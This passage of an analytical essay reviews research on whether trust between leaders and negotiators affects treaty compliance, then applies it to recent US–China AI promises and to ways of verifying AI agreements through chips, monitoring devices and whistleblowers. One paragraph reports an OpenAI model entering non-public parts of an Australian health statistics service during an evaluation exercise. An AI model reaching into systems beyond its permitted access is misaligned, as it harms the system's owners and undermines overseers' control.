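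Secure leaders may also be more likely to hold summits. *Cold War Tango*, which uses a dataset of US–Soviet summits, finds that leaders' time in office and job security influenced when they wanted to meet more than strategic or economic concerns did. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, found that leaders who exchanged visits with the US president were much less likely to lose office that year. A visit may help a leader survive, but in their formal model, *A global game of diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2019), foreign leaders also prefer to visit incumbents who already look safe. A secure leader has a better chance of carrying out an agreement, so agreements that follow many summits could last longer even if the summits did not change the participants' opinions of each other.

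Leaders' backgrounds have one advantage over meetings as a measure. Leaders acquire most of their background before taking office, so a thaw between two countries can't have caused it. In *Leader similarity and international conflict*, DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025) used 58 traits and life experiences to score how alike pairs of leaders were. From 1946 to 2004, countries whose leaders were more alike had fewer military disputes with each other, at every level of hostility. They expected this because psychologists have found that people trust those who seem similar to them, but they did not observe whether the leaders trusted each other. They controlled for many other causes of conflict, but countries with similar politics may still choose similar leaders and also have less to fight about.

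Using 141,025 observations from between 1950 and 2002, Berkemeier (2018) argues in *Relationships Matter* that leaders with a shared identity are more likely to reach nuclear cooperation agreements. That result concerns reaching agreements rather than keeping them, and these agreements are mostly about sharing civilian technology rather than limiting weapons.

For *Evolution of Treaties* (2025), Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten treaties. He concluded that trust may make an arms control treaty more likely and the process smoother, but is not essential. He used "trust" to mean the belief that the other party genuinely supports the treaty, which does not require knowing anyone personally. He chose the ten treaties partly by how many states had ratified them and how well states had complied, so it is hard to tell whether trust distinguishes successful treaties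 from failed ones.

### How selection can imitate an effect

Negotiators may get on best when their governments already want compatible things, so rapport could falsely appear to cause compliance. This would be a selection effect, in which a "treatment" seems to cause an outcome because the cases that received it already differed from the rest.

Suppose 100 pairs of states sign agreements. Forty pairs have compatible interests and comply 90% of the time. The other 60 have conflicting interests and comply 40% of the time. Rapport forms in 30 of the 40 compatible pairs and 12 of the 60 conflicting pairs, and it has no effect on compliance.

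| Interests | Pairs with rapport | Of these, comply | Pairs without rapport | Of these, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Conflicting | 12 | 4.8 | 48 | 19.2 |
| All pairs | 42 | 31.8 (76%) | 58 | 28.2 (49%) |

A researcher who compared the two totals would find compliance 27 points higher where there was rapport, even though rapport had no effect on compliance. The difference would disappear if the researcher analyzed compatible and conflicting pairs separately.

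Controlling for interests requires researchers to know which pairs have compatible interests. Suppose they misclassify 20% of the compatible pairs and 20% of the conflicting ones, which would be a low error rate for judging what governments want. Among the pairs they label compatible, compliance is then about 85% with rapport and 63% without. Among those they label conflicting, it is 59% with rapport and 42% without. Most of the false effect of rapport remains, and it looks more convincing because the researchers appear to have controlled for interests.

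Selection can also make rapport look harmful. Suppose the same 100 pairs are still negotiating. All 40 compatible pairs will sign whether or not their negotiators get on, but conflicting pairs will sign only if their negotiators do. The signed agreements then include 42 with rapport, of which 76% survive, and ten without it, of which 90% survive. A study of signed treaties alone would find compliance 14 points lower with rapport, even though rapport made no pair less likely to comply. It would also leave out the benefit of rapport, which is 12 extra agreements, about five of which the parties keep.

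### Whether treaties change what their members do

Scholars have debated the same problem in studies of the effect of treaty membership. The most detailed exchange concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used yearly data on up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for states that had not. In an earlier study of the same data, Simmons controlled for economic conditions and other measurable differences and estimated that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

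Von Stein objected that the IMF usually urges states to accept the article only after they have removed most of their restrictions. As signing approached, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Some causes of signing and later behaviour may be impossible to measure, and von Stein cites "trust" as an example from other research. Her statistical model therefore estimates the two together and allows their unmeasured causes to be correlated. The estimated effect of signing is 13 points in the first year after a state lifts its restrictions and almost nothing after that. She concluded that the article mainly screens its members by admitting governments that would have behaved well anyway.

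Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen out governments unlikely to comply and constrain those that sign. A government that signs usually means to comply, but it may later face temptations it did not foresee, and the reputation it staked by signing then gives it a reason to resist them. They added that governments might behave well before signing because they are preparing to join, in which case that behaviour is also an effect of the treaty.

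They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they kept her other choices but removed the allowance for unmeasured causes, the estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points for states that had restricted payments in the past year. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's therefore came from other decisions, such as how to account for the time since a state last imposed restrictions.

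Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each signatory with a non-signatory that looked nearly identical beforehand. They had 66 signatories and 1,634 possible comparisons, each a six-year stretch of one country's history. They matched on restrictions in the previous four years and on signs that a government wanted to open its economy. Only 42 to 47 signatories had a close enough match. For these, signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

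Von Stein's 13 points fall well within that interval, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both find that signing made some difference at first, but they disagree about how much and for how long. Neither method would settle whether personal trust affects compliance. Matching cannot correct for a difference nobody has measured, and von Stein's model can do so only by assuming that the unmeasured causes follow a particular statistical distribution. Arms control also has far fewer cases than monetary policy, and hidden missiles are harder to observe than currency rules.

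The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has attracted more statistical work than any other arms control agreement. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection by estimating governments' existing attitudes toward proliferation from their commitments to other nuclear treaties. With that control, members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of the 13 earlier studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

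CSIS, a Washington research institute, asks whether statistics can show the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly every state has joined, so the few that stayed out are a poor comparison, and the treaty probably changed their behaviour too by making nuclear technology harder to buy. Few governments have ever tried to build a bomb, so reclassifying one or two of them can change the result. If researchers can't agree on the effect of the treaty itself, they are unlikely to find the effect of friendships among its negotiators in the same data.

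### When leaders leave office

A change of leader ends a personal relationship but leaves the treaty in place, so turnover is a useful test of whether compliance depends on that relationship. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether states keep their military alliances after such changes. Autocracies were more likely to break an alliance early when the new leader depended on different domestic groups than the previous leader had. Such a change had no clear effect in democracies.

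Leadership change harms autocracies' alliances more than democracies', which does not fit well with the idea that personal relationships hold alliances together. An election that replaces a leader ends a personal relationship just as a coup does, so democracies' alliances should suffer as much. Domestic interests better explain the result in autocracies, and institutions that outlast a leader better explain it in democracies. However, allies already share an enemy or some other common interest. Rivals may depend more on personal trust, and their agreements may be more fragile if that trust is lost.

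Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith proposed another way leadership turnover could matter. In their theory, governments punish the individual leader who cheated rather than the country, and offer the next leader a fresh start. This gives citizens who want to restore cooperation a reason to remove the leader who cheated, and a leader who expects this is less likely to cheat. The threat works best where citizens can easily replace their leaders.

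The successor in the earlier example cheated because he stood to gain 15 and had only a 30% chance of being caught and losing 40. If he also values his office at 30 and has a 50% chance of losing it if caught, his average loss if caught rises to 55. His expected loss from cheating is then 16.5, which is more than the 15 he would gain, so he complies. If he were a dictator with only a 5% chance of losing office if caught, his expected loss would be about 12.5 and he would still cheat.

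McGillivray and Smith later found that changes of leader disrupted trade between states much more in autocracies than in democracies. That is consistent with their theory, but the disruption may also have occurred because new autocrats had different economic policies. The theory adds to the enforcement view by attaching reputation to individual leaders. It doesn't require leaders to know each other, because a government can refuse to deal with a proven cheat it has never met. A new leader is harder to offer a fresh start in arms control than in trade, because a secret missile force remains after the leader who built it has gone.

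Turnover can also stop an agreement before it takes effect. In *Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues used the Uppsala database's 128 agreements to study why some states sign but don't ratify. They found no statistically significant relationship between the share of signatories that had not ratified and the number of verification mechanisms, provisions for settling disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral. If anything, agreements with more demanding verification had slightly fuller ratification. They suspect that domestic politics explains why some states don't ratify, partly because a long wait gives the government more time to change, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research. Because their method counts weak and strong inspection mechanisms equally, the quality of inspections may still matter. Their result also concerns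 ratification, which can be complete even when compliance is poor.

### A study that could separate trust from interests

A better study would start with agreements that governments proposed, including those they never signed. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, a dataset of proposals since 1945, provides such a list. Researchers could then see whether rapport led governments to sign risky agreements. If it did, a study of signed agreements alone could make rapport look harmful, because risky agreements are more likely to be broken.

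Researchers would need to measure rapport and trust from evidence recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Memoirs are unsuitable because negotiators wrote them afterwards. Letters, diaries and reports from the time are better, particularly if scorers cannot see the negotiators' names or how the talks ended. Scorers should rate liking a counterpart separately from believing him, and record whether each negotiator had a say in his government's decision. Different people should score the two governments' interests, using military plans, budgets and internal debates. Otherwise a scorer who reads that two men were friends may conclude that their countries had little to quarrel about.

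The study would also have to control for verification and for how much each state gave up. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify* scores verification in 31 agreements, using features such as how much access inspectors get, how independent they are and whether inspections happen automatically.

Compliance is harder to measure. Researchers should check each obligation in each year, and record secret cheating, disputed conduct, open withdrawal and expiry separately. Accusations made at the time are a biased measure, since trust may discourage them. If trust halved accusations but left violations unchanged, counting accusations would make it look as if trust had halved violations. Later evidence from archives, defectors or inspections after a change of regime would be more reliable, but it exists for only some states.

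Even with all these measurements, negotiators who got on well might differ from the others in ways nobody recorded. It would help to have a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes one factor more or less at random. In *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021) studied how leaders' visits affect foreign opinion. They compared survey answers from before and after each of 86 visits, according to *Does UNGA Matter?*, a review by the American foreign policy group fp21. Approval of the visiting leader rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The comparison works because public opinion has little time to change for other reasons.

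In arms control, the most promising event for studying the effect of personal trust is a routine change of staff on a consultative commission. When a posting ends on a date fixed long before, a working relationship ends, but the treaty, the inspectors and the governments' interests stay much the same. Researchers could compare how long the commission took to settle questions before and after the change. Because a newcomer also knows less about the treaty, the fairest comparison is between newcomers who already knew their counterpart and equally experienced newcomers who did not. A leader's sudden death is a weaker test because it often changes the government's policy as well.

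The commission's questions would also provide more cases than treaties do. Suppose compliance is 60% without rapport between negotiators and 70% with it. Even if rapport were randomly distributed, researchers would need about 350 agreements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Uppsala database has 128 agreements. If negotiators had rapport in half of them, researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 22 percentage points or more. A single busy commission may handle dozens of questions, though several from the same dispute would provide less evidence than as many from separate disputes. Most commission records are still secret.

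## What experiments show about rapport and keeping a bargain

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the selection problem, because the researcher chooses at random who may talk before they bargain. The researcher can also see who cheats, even when the victim can't. Most negotiation experiments end when the two sides agree, so they can't show whether people comply. A smaller number also measure what people do after the deal.

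### How hard people work after signing

Mislin, Campagna and Bottom (2011, *After the deal*) ran two experiments in which people negotiated an employment contract, and then measured how much effort the employee put into the job. Mislin gave the design and preliminary results in *Negotiations*, a lecture on an earlier analysis of the same experiments.

In the first experiment, 256 undergraduates dealt with each other only by computer. Some pairs could chat for ten minutes before the employer offered a wage, a bonus for success, or both. The employee then spent nothing, $5 or $8.50 on effort, which gave the project a 0%, 50% or 80% chance of success. A project could fail even when the employee had worked hard, so failure did not prove shirking.

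An employee who cares only about money needs a bonus of at least $11.67 to choose the highest effort, because the last increase in effort costs $3.50 and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Employers who had chatted offered an average bonus of $12.48 and a wage of $7.68, while those who had not chatted offered a bonus of $10.60 and a wage of $5.56. Talking therefore raised the average bonus above the minimum needed for the highest effort.

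In Mislin's early analysis, chatting had no direct effect on effort. Employees who thought the employer kind and honest did work harder, but this relationship shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for pay. The published article, however, concludes that talk helped to build trust, and that trust promoted effort alongside a sufficient bonus. The researchers randomly assigned who chatted, but not how much employees trusted their employer, and a generous offer may itself have made an employer seem trustworthy.

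Talk may have worked here partly by improving the terms. If rapport between negotiators also improves the terms, it would help compliance by producing a treaty that both governments have more reason to keep, and that benefit could continue after the negotiators have left their posts.

Good mood was less useful. Showing employers a cheerful film before the negotiation had no discernible effect on the employees' effort. In the second experiment the employees watched the film, and its effect on their effort depended on their contract. Mislin's estimates, from 61 employees, imply that those in a neutral mood spent about $3.27 on effort under fixed pay and $4.18 when they could earn a bonus. Cheerful employees spent about $3.68 under fixed pay and $3.62 with a possible bonus. Cheerfulness seems to have raised effort under fixed pay but weakened the bonus as an incentive, though mood and contract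 together explained only about 6% of the variation in effort. Small talk before the contract also made employees more willing to risk their own money in a later exchange with the employer. This is trust in the sense of accepting vulnerability, but it concerned a new deal rather than compliance with the existing one.

Strong contracts may also make trust harder to build. In two experiments published in 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people whose partners cooperated under a binding contract attributed the cooperation to the contract, while people with a non-binding contract attributed it more to the partner. By the same logic, years of Soviet and Russian compliance under close inspection gave Washington little evidence of what Moscow would do after the INF inspectors left in 2001.

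Negotiating can reduce later effort. Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, compared people who had bargained over their pay with people who had received a fixed offer, usually of the same amount. Both groups then did a dull task that earned money for their supposed employer but nothing more for themselves. In the first of six studies, 211 people counted how often the letter "e" appeared in strings of letters. Those who had negotiated got an average of 24.7 strings right, and the others 34.2. The negotiators also saw more conflict between their own interests and the employer's, and this perception accounted statistically for much of the difference.

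Another of the studies, with 190 people, tested whether meeting in person would help. Meeting the employer face to face improved the relationship, and people who did so saw less conflict than those who used a computer. But it did not clearly improve what they did afterwards. Negotiators who had met in person got 21.7 strings right, compared with 21.2 for those who had negotiated online.

In a study of 188 people that also measured trust, those who trusted the employer more did more work. Trust no longer predicted work once Hart and Schweitzer controlled for perceived conflict. Trust and perceived conflict are hard to separate here because participants rated both after finishing the task. The comparison with a fixed offer also applies poorly to arms control, where the usual alternative to a negotiated treaty is no treaty.

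Anger in a negotiation could make the side that used it more likely to keep the bargain and the other side less likely. Across five studies, *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* (Campagna, Mislin and Bottom, 2019) found that negotiators who used anger as a tactic felt guilty afterwards and thought their counterparts trusted them less. They then cooperated more in carrying out the deal, even when they lost something by doing so. However, Hart and Schweitzer cite earlier experiments in which people who had faced an angry negotiator were less trusting and more likely to abandon an accepted deal for a competing offer.

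### Why talking increases cooperation

A larger body of research uses social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication between players affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who had talked face to face would cooperate more than about 89% of people who had not communicated, and the average person who had used written messages would cooperate more than about 68% of them.

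Those averages come from different experiments, so something besides the medium may explain part of the gap. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, which suggests that two-sided bargains benefit less than the overall average.

In a conversation, people see each other, learn about each other and can make promises. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) separated these by varying what pairs could do before playing a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned €8 if both cooperated and €4 if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned €12 and left the partner with nothing. The prediction gap in the table is the chance of cooperation people assigned to partners who did cooperate, minus the chance they assigned to partners who did not. A perfect judge would score 100 points.

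| What the pair did before choosing | Players who cooperated | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they met only afterwards) | 21% | 6 points |
| Sat together in silence for ten seconds | 24% | 2 points |
| Talked for two minutes, without promises | 43% | 16 points |
| Talked for two minutes, with promises allowed | 77% | 37 points |

Seeing the other person in silence for ten seconds made almost no difference to cooperation, though this is a weak test of liking. Conversation without promises nearly doubled cooperation, and allowing promises raised it much further. He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the total increase to people learning whether their partner was likely to cooperate, and 26% to people feeling bound by their own promises. They based these estimates on the players' stated beliefs, which may not be wholly honest, since someone who plans to cheat has a motive to say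 he expected his partner to cheat too.

The 74% matters most to a government that would break an agreement out of fear, and the 26% to one tempted to cheat. This distinction may help explain why meeting in person had so little effect on Hart and Schweitzer's workers. Their pay was already fixed, so they did not need to predict what the employer would do.

Of the 74 people who could make promises, 61 did, and 54 of those cooperated. Anyone who believed every promise would have been right 89% of the time, without needing to be good at spotting liars. Only 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated, so silence also helped predict whether someone would cooperate. A government in treaty talks cannot stay silent, because if it wants the other side's restraint it has to promise its own, whether or not it intends to cheat. Treaty promises should therefore separate honest parties from dishonest ones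 less well than the promises in this experiment did.

### Guilt and the wish to keep one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) used a game that resembles an agreement without inspections. Player A can take a safe $5 or rely on player B. If A relies on B, B can either cheat, which gives B $14 and A nothing, or cooperate and get $10. When B cooperates, A has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing, so a player A who gets nothing can't tell whether B cheated.

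When B, who had the chance to cheat, could first send A a written message, B's rate of cooperation rose from 44% to 67%. Messages to B from A, the person at risk, did not help. Across this game and a version with a safer alternative for A, 79% of the Bs who made a promise cooperated, compared with 33% of those who could have sent one but didn't.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt. Suppose B thinks that A puts the chance of cooperation at q. Since A expects $10 on average if B cooperates, cheating disappoints A by 10q dollars. If each dollar of disappointment costs B an amount c in guilt, B cooperates when

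10cq > 4,

where 4 is what B gains by cheating. If c is 0.5, B has to believe that A's confidence is above 80%. A promise can help by raising that confidence, which makes cheating feel worse. As the theory predicts, the Bs who cooperated thought that A expected more of them. But they might also have decided to cooperate for some other reason and assumed that A could foresee it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate guilt about disappointing someone from the wish to keep one's own word. 192 students exchanged messages in pairs, and one randomly chosen member of each pair then got the power to cheat. Half of these deciders received a new partner. They could read the new partner's earlier conversation, and nearly always did. The partners did not know about the switch, so someone who had received a promise expected about the same treatment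 either way.

Deciders who had made a promise to their partner cooperated 73% of the time. When they had made a promise but then faced a new partner, they cooperated 54% of the time if that partner had received a promise from someone else and 52% if the partner had received none. Breaking their own promise or someone else's would have disappointed the partner about equally, so guilt about disappointing others cannot explain why people kept their own promises much more often.

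The wording of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a bare, ready-made promise, and behaviour was much the same as when players could send nothing. A leader's signature on a text that lawyers drafted may be closer to this bare promise than to one in the leader's own words, although a treaty has legal force that neither kind of promise had in the experiments.

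The original result has held up in similar games. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to test whether people had kept promises only to protect their reputation, and got statistically indistinguishable results. The cause is less settled. In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, described by He and colleagues, people tended to keep written promises even when they knew the other player had never received them. People who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, rather than being made trustworthy by them. If so, a leader can learn something about a counterpart from a promise, but obtaining one does little to make the counterpart more trustworthy.

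### From a player to a government

Vanberg's switched partners are a rough laboratory version of a change of leader. The new decider knows about the promise and knows that the other side is relying on it, but did not make it. Suppose that, in the earlier model of cheating, breaking one's own promise adds a personal cost, m, to the expected penalty, d × L. A leader whose gain from cheating is g then complies if

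d × L + m > g.

The successor in the earlier example cheats because the gain of 15 exceeds the expected penalty of 12. If m is 4, a leader who had made the promise personally would not cheat, because the gain of 15 is less than 12 + 4 = 16. The promise changes the outcome only when the gain is between 12 and 16, and only while the person who made it is in office.

Real successors inherit a treaty that still binds their country and officials who go on applying it. Vanberg's subjects had no such institutions, only a record of someone else's conversation. The experiment therefore isolated the effect of a personal promise after the person who made it had gone, and that effect was close to zero.

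Governments also decide in groups, and this may weaken promises even before anyone leaves office. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) had individuals and two-person teams play Charness and Dufwenberg's game. Both sent a clear promise to cooperate about 56% of the time, but individuals kept 60% of these promises and teams kept 27%. Relying on an individual's promise was worth $6.00 on average, compared with $5 for the safe choice and $2.70 for relying on a team's promise. Yet communication made the other side more willing to take the risk.

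When one team member decided alone and a silent partner shared the earnings, cooperation rose to between 61% and 65%, higher than for individuals. Loyalty to a teammate therefore does not seem to explain why teams that discussed their decisions cooperated less. Nielsen and colleagues think discussion lets teammates reassure each other that selfishness is acceptable. In one team, a player asked whether cheating made them a bad person, and the other replied that it did but was "worth the guilt". Someone deciding alone may not want to look selfish to a partner who can guess what happened from the payment.

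This is a reason not to assume that a government is as sincere as its leader. It may overstate the danger, because each team was two students with the same financial interest. A cabinet or foreign ministry usually includes people who will argue for keeping the agreement, some of them because they negotiated it. But the offices that have to carry it out may lack such people. At General Motors, according to Tufts Magazine, the executives who had to carry out the company's deals lacked the relationships that its negotiating teams had formed. Most of these experiments do not test for this problem, because the person who makes the bargain also carries it out.

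A delay between making a promise and acting on it may matter less than it seems. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider had 707 students in Zurich and at Yale play a similar game, in which some had to decide whether to cooperate three weeks after sending their message. The cooperation rate was 35–38% without communication and 54–57% with it, whether people decided at once, within a day of leaving the laboratory, or three weeks later. About 90% of those who waited correctly recalled whether they had made a promise. Communication clearly still had an effect after three weeks, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the effect had shrunk by half. The promiser's interests, colleagues and beliefs about the other side also had little reason to change in three weeks, whereas all of them usually change over the life of a treaty.

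Players also had little to gain by cheating: $4 in Charness and Dufwenberg's game and $12 in Ederer and Schneider's. A leader who believes that a secret weapon could save the country has much more to gain, and may even think it a duty to break a promise. These experiments do not show whether the discomfort of breaking one's word grows with the stakes. If it stays about the same, it will matter in minor disputes but hardly at all when a government thinks its survival is at risk.

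Most of the subjects were students or paid online workers, and diplomats could be more or less likely than they were to keep a promise. Diplomats expect to meet again, so a broken promise can damage a career. But they also work under instructions, and may feel less guilt about a lie their government told them to tell.

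## What this implies for agreements on AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their presidents have made each other several promises about it in person. The promises are short, neither side can verify that the other is keeping them, and the two governments describe some of them differently. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping say they get on very well, and the arms control record gives some idea of how much a good relationship between leaders helps ensure that such promises are kept.

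### What Washington and Beijing have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed, in the White House's words, the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting included the same point. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also set no limits on using software to detect an attack or recommend a response. The two governments had held one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva that May, and did not hold another before Biden left office.

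Trump and Xi took up the subject in 2026. In September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each side alert the other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. When Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

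*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the two countries promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but the American text refers to "SI", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese text refers to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. The difference is trivial by itself, but the channel will need an exact definition of the systems it covers.

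It will also need a definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly which incidents it would report, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert. The article also describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model entered a Chinese government system in the same way, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for espionage, and the public texts don't settle whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about it.

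In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described an understanding on military AI in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

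These are different rules. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first but probably not the second. A general who orders an attack and then lets drones choose their own targets would satisfy the third. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

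Vague wording has helped both leaders before. After their Beijing summit in May 2026, the Chinese and U.S. governments both spoke of "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. Such ambiguity makes it easier to announce an agreement but harder to tell later whether anyone has broken it.

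Trump and Xi are clearly friendly in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two men hugged briefly. But three days before their meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders' friendliness has therefore not yet led Washington to relax the restriction that most limits Chinese AI.

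Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting.

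Independent checks would go well beyond anything Washington and Beijing have announced. They would also be hard to get from Trump, who spoke in Shenzhen against global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The first aim also has a technical problem. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A government that sincerely believes it controls its AI therefore can't yet prove this to itself or to inspectors, whereas it could show inspectors the wreckage of missiles it had destroyed.

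### How states could check a promise about AI

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, which produces a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could never be sure that a state had deleted every copy, so verification proposals mostly concern the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

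*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. The paper treats the layers as largely independent, so a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another.

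If the six layers really were independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it about 88% of the time. A state that hid an entire data centre would escape the layers that depend on equipment at declared sites, but the three that depend on people would still expose it about 66% of the time. That would deter the successor in the earlier example, who complies if the chance of detection is above 37.5%.

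In the chip layer, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, which uses it to sign a statement of which software is running. An inspector in another country can check the signature. However, the owner has physical access to the chip and may have a laboratory good enough to extract the key or alter the hardware. The inspecting state also has to trust the manufacturer. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it wants to build its own. Any scheme would therefore have to cover Chinese chips that Americans did not design.

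A monitoring device could measure a chip's power use or record the traffic between chips. Training one large model usually requires heavy traffic among thousands of chips, while a model can answer customers' questions on a small group of them. This difference is useful but imperfect, because in some newer training methods a model produces answers and learns from them, which looks much like serving customers.

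Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct test in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and the developer would separately keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips and re-run small parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched. Records from a concealed run would not match any training the developer had declared.

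Random sampling works much better for chips than for missiles. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner uses 2,000 of them for a secret run. An inspector who checks 150 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. Under New START, inspectors could check ten missiles a year, which gave them only an 18% chance of finding a violation involving 2% of the missiles.

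This works only for chips the inspectors know about. To find the rest, they would compare governments' declarations with manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. If a country owns a million chips and the records are wrong by 1%, it could be hiding 10,000. That many chips like Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, could carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, somewhat more than outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Training a leading model now takes much more, so the gap might be tolerable at first, but it would become more dangerous as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

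People working on a secret project could reveal what the equipment misses. If 300 people work on the project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If it is a military project with carefully chosen staff, and each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that falls to about 26%. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected, which suggests that the lower figure may be more realistic for states.

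| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, electricity and sales records | Where large data centres are and roughly how many chips they hold | Not what the chips are doing | Usable now |
| Declarations and site visits | Whether sites and chip numbers match the records | May expose commercial or military secrets | Usable now if governments consent |
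| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Staff may fear punishment | Usable now, less so in military projects |
| Signed reports from chips | Which software is running | Owners may tamper with the chips | Basic features exist but need strengthening |
| Attached monitoring devices | Whether traffic and power match the declared work | Tampering and leaks | Need development and hostile testing |
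| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared run really took place | Needs the developer's data and a secure site | Needs development |

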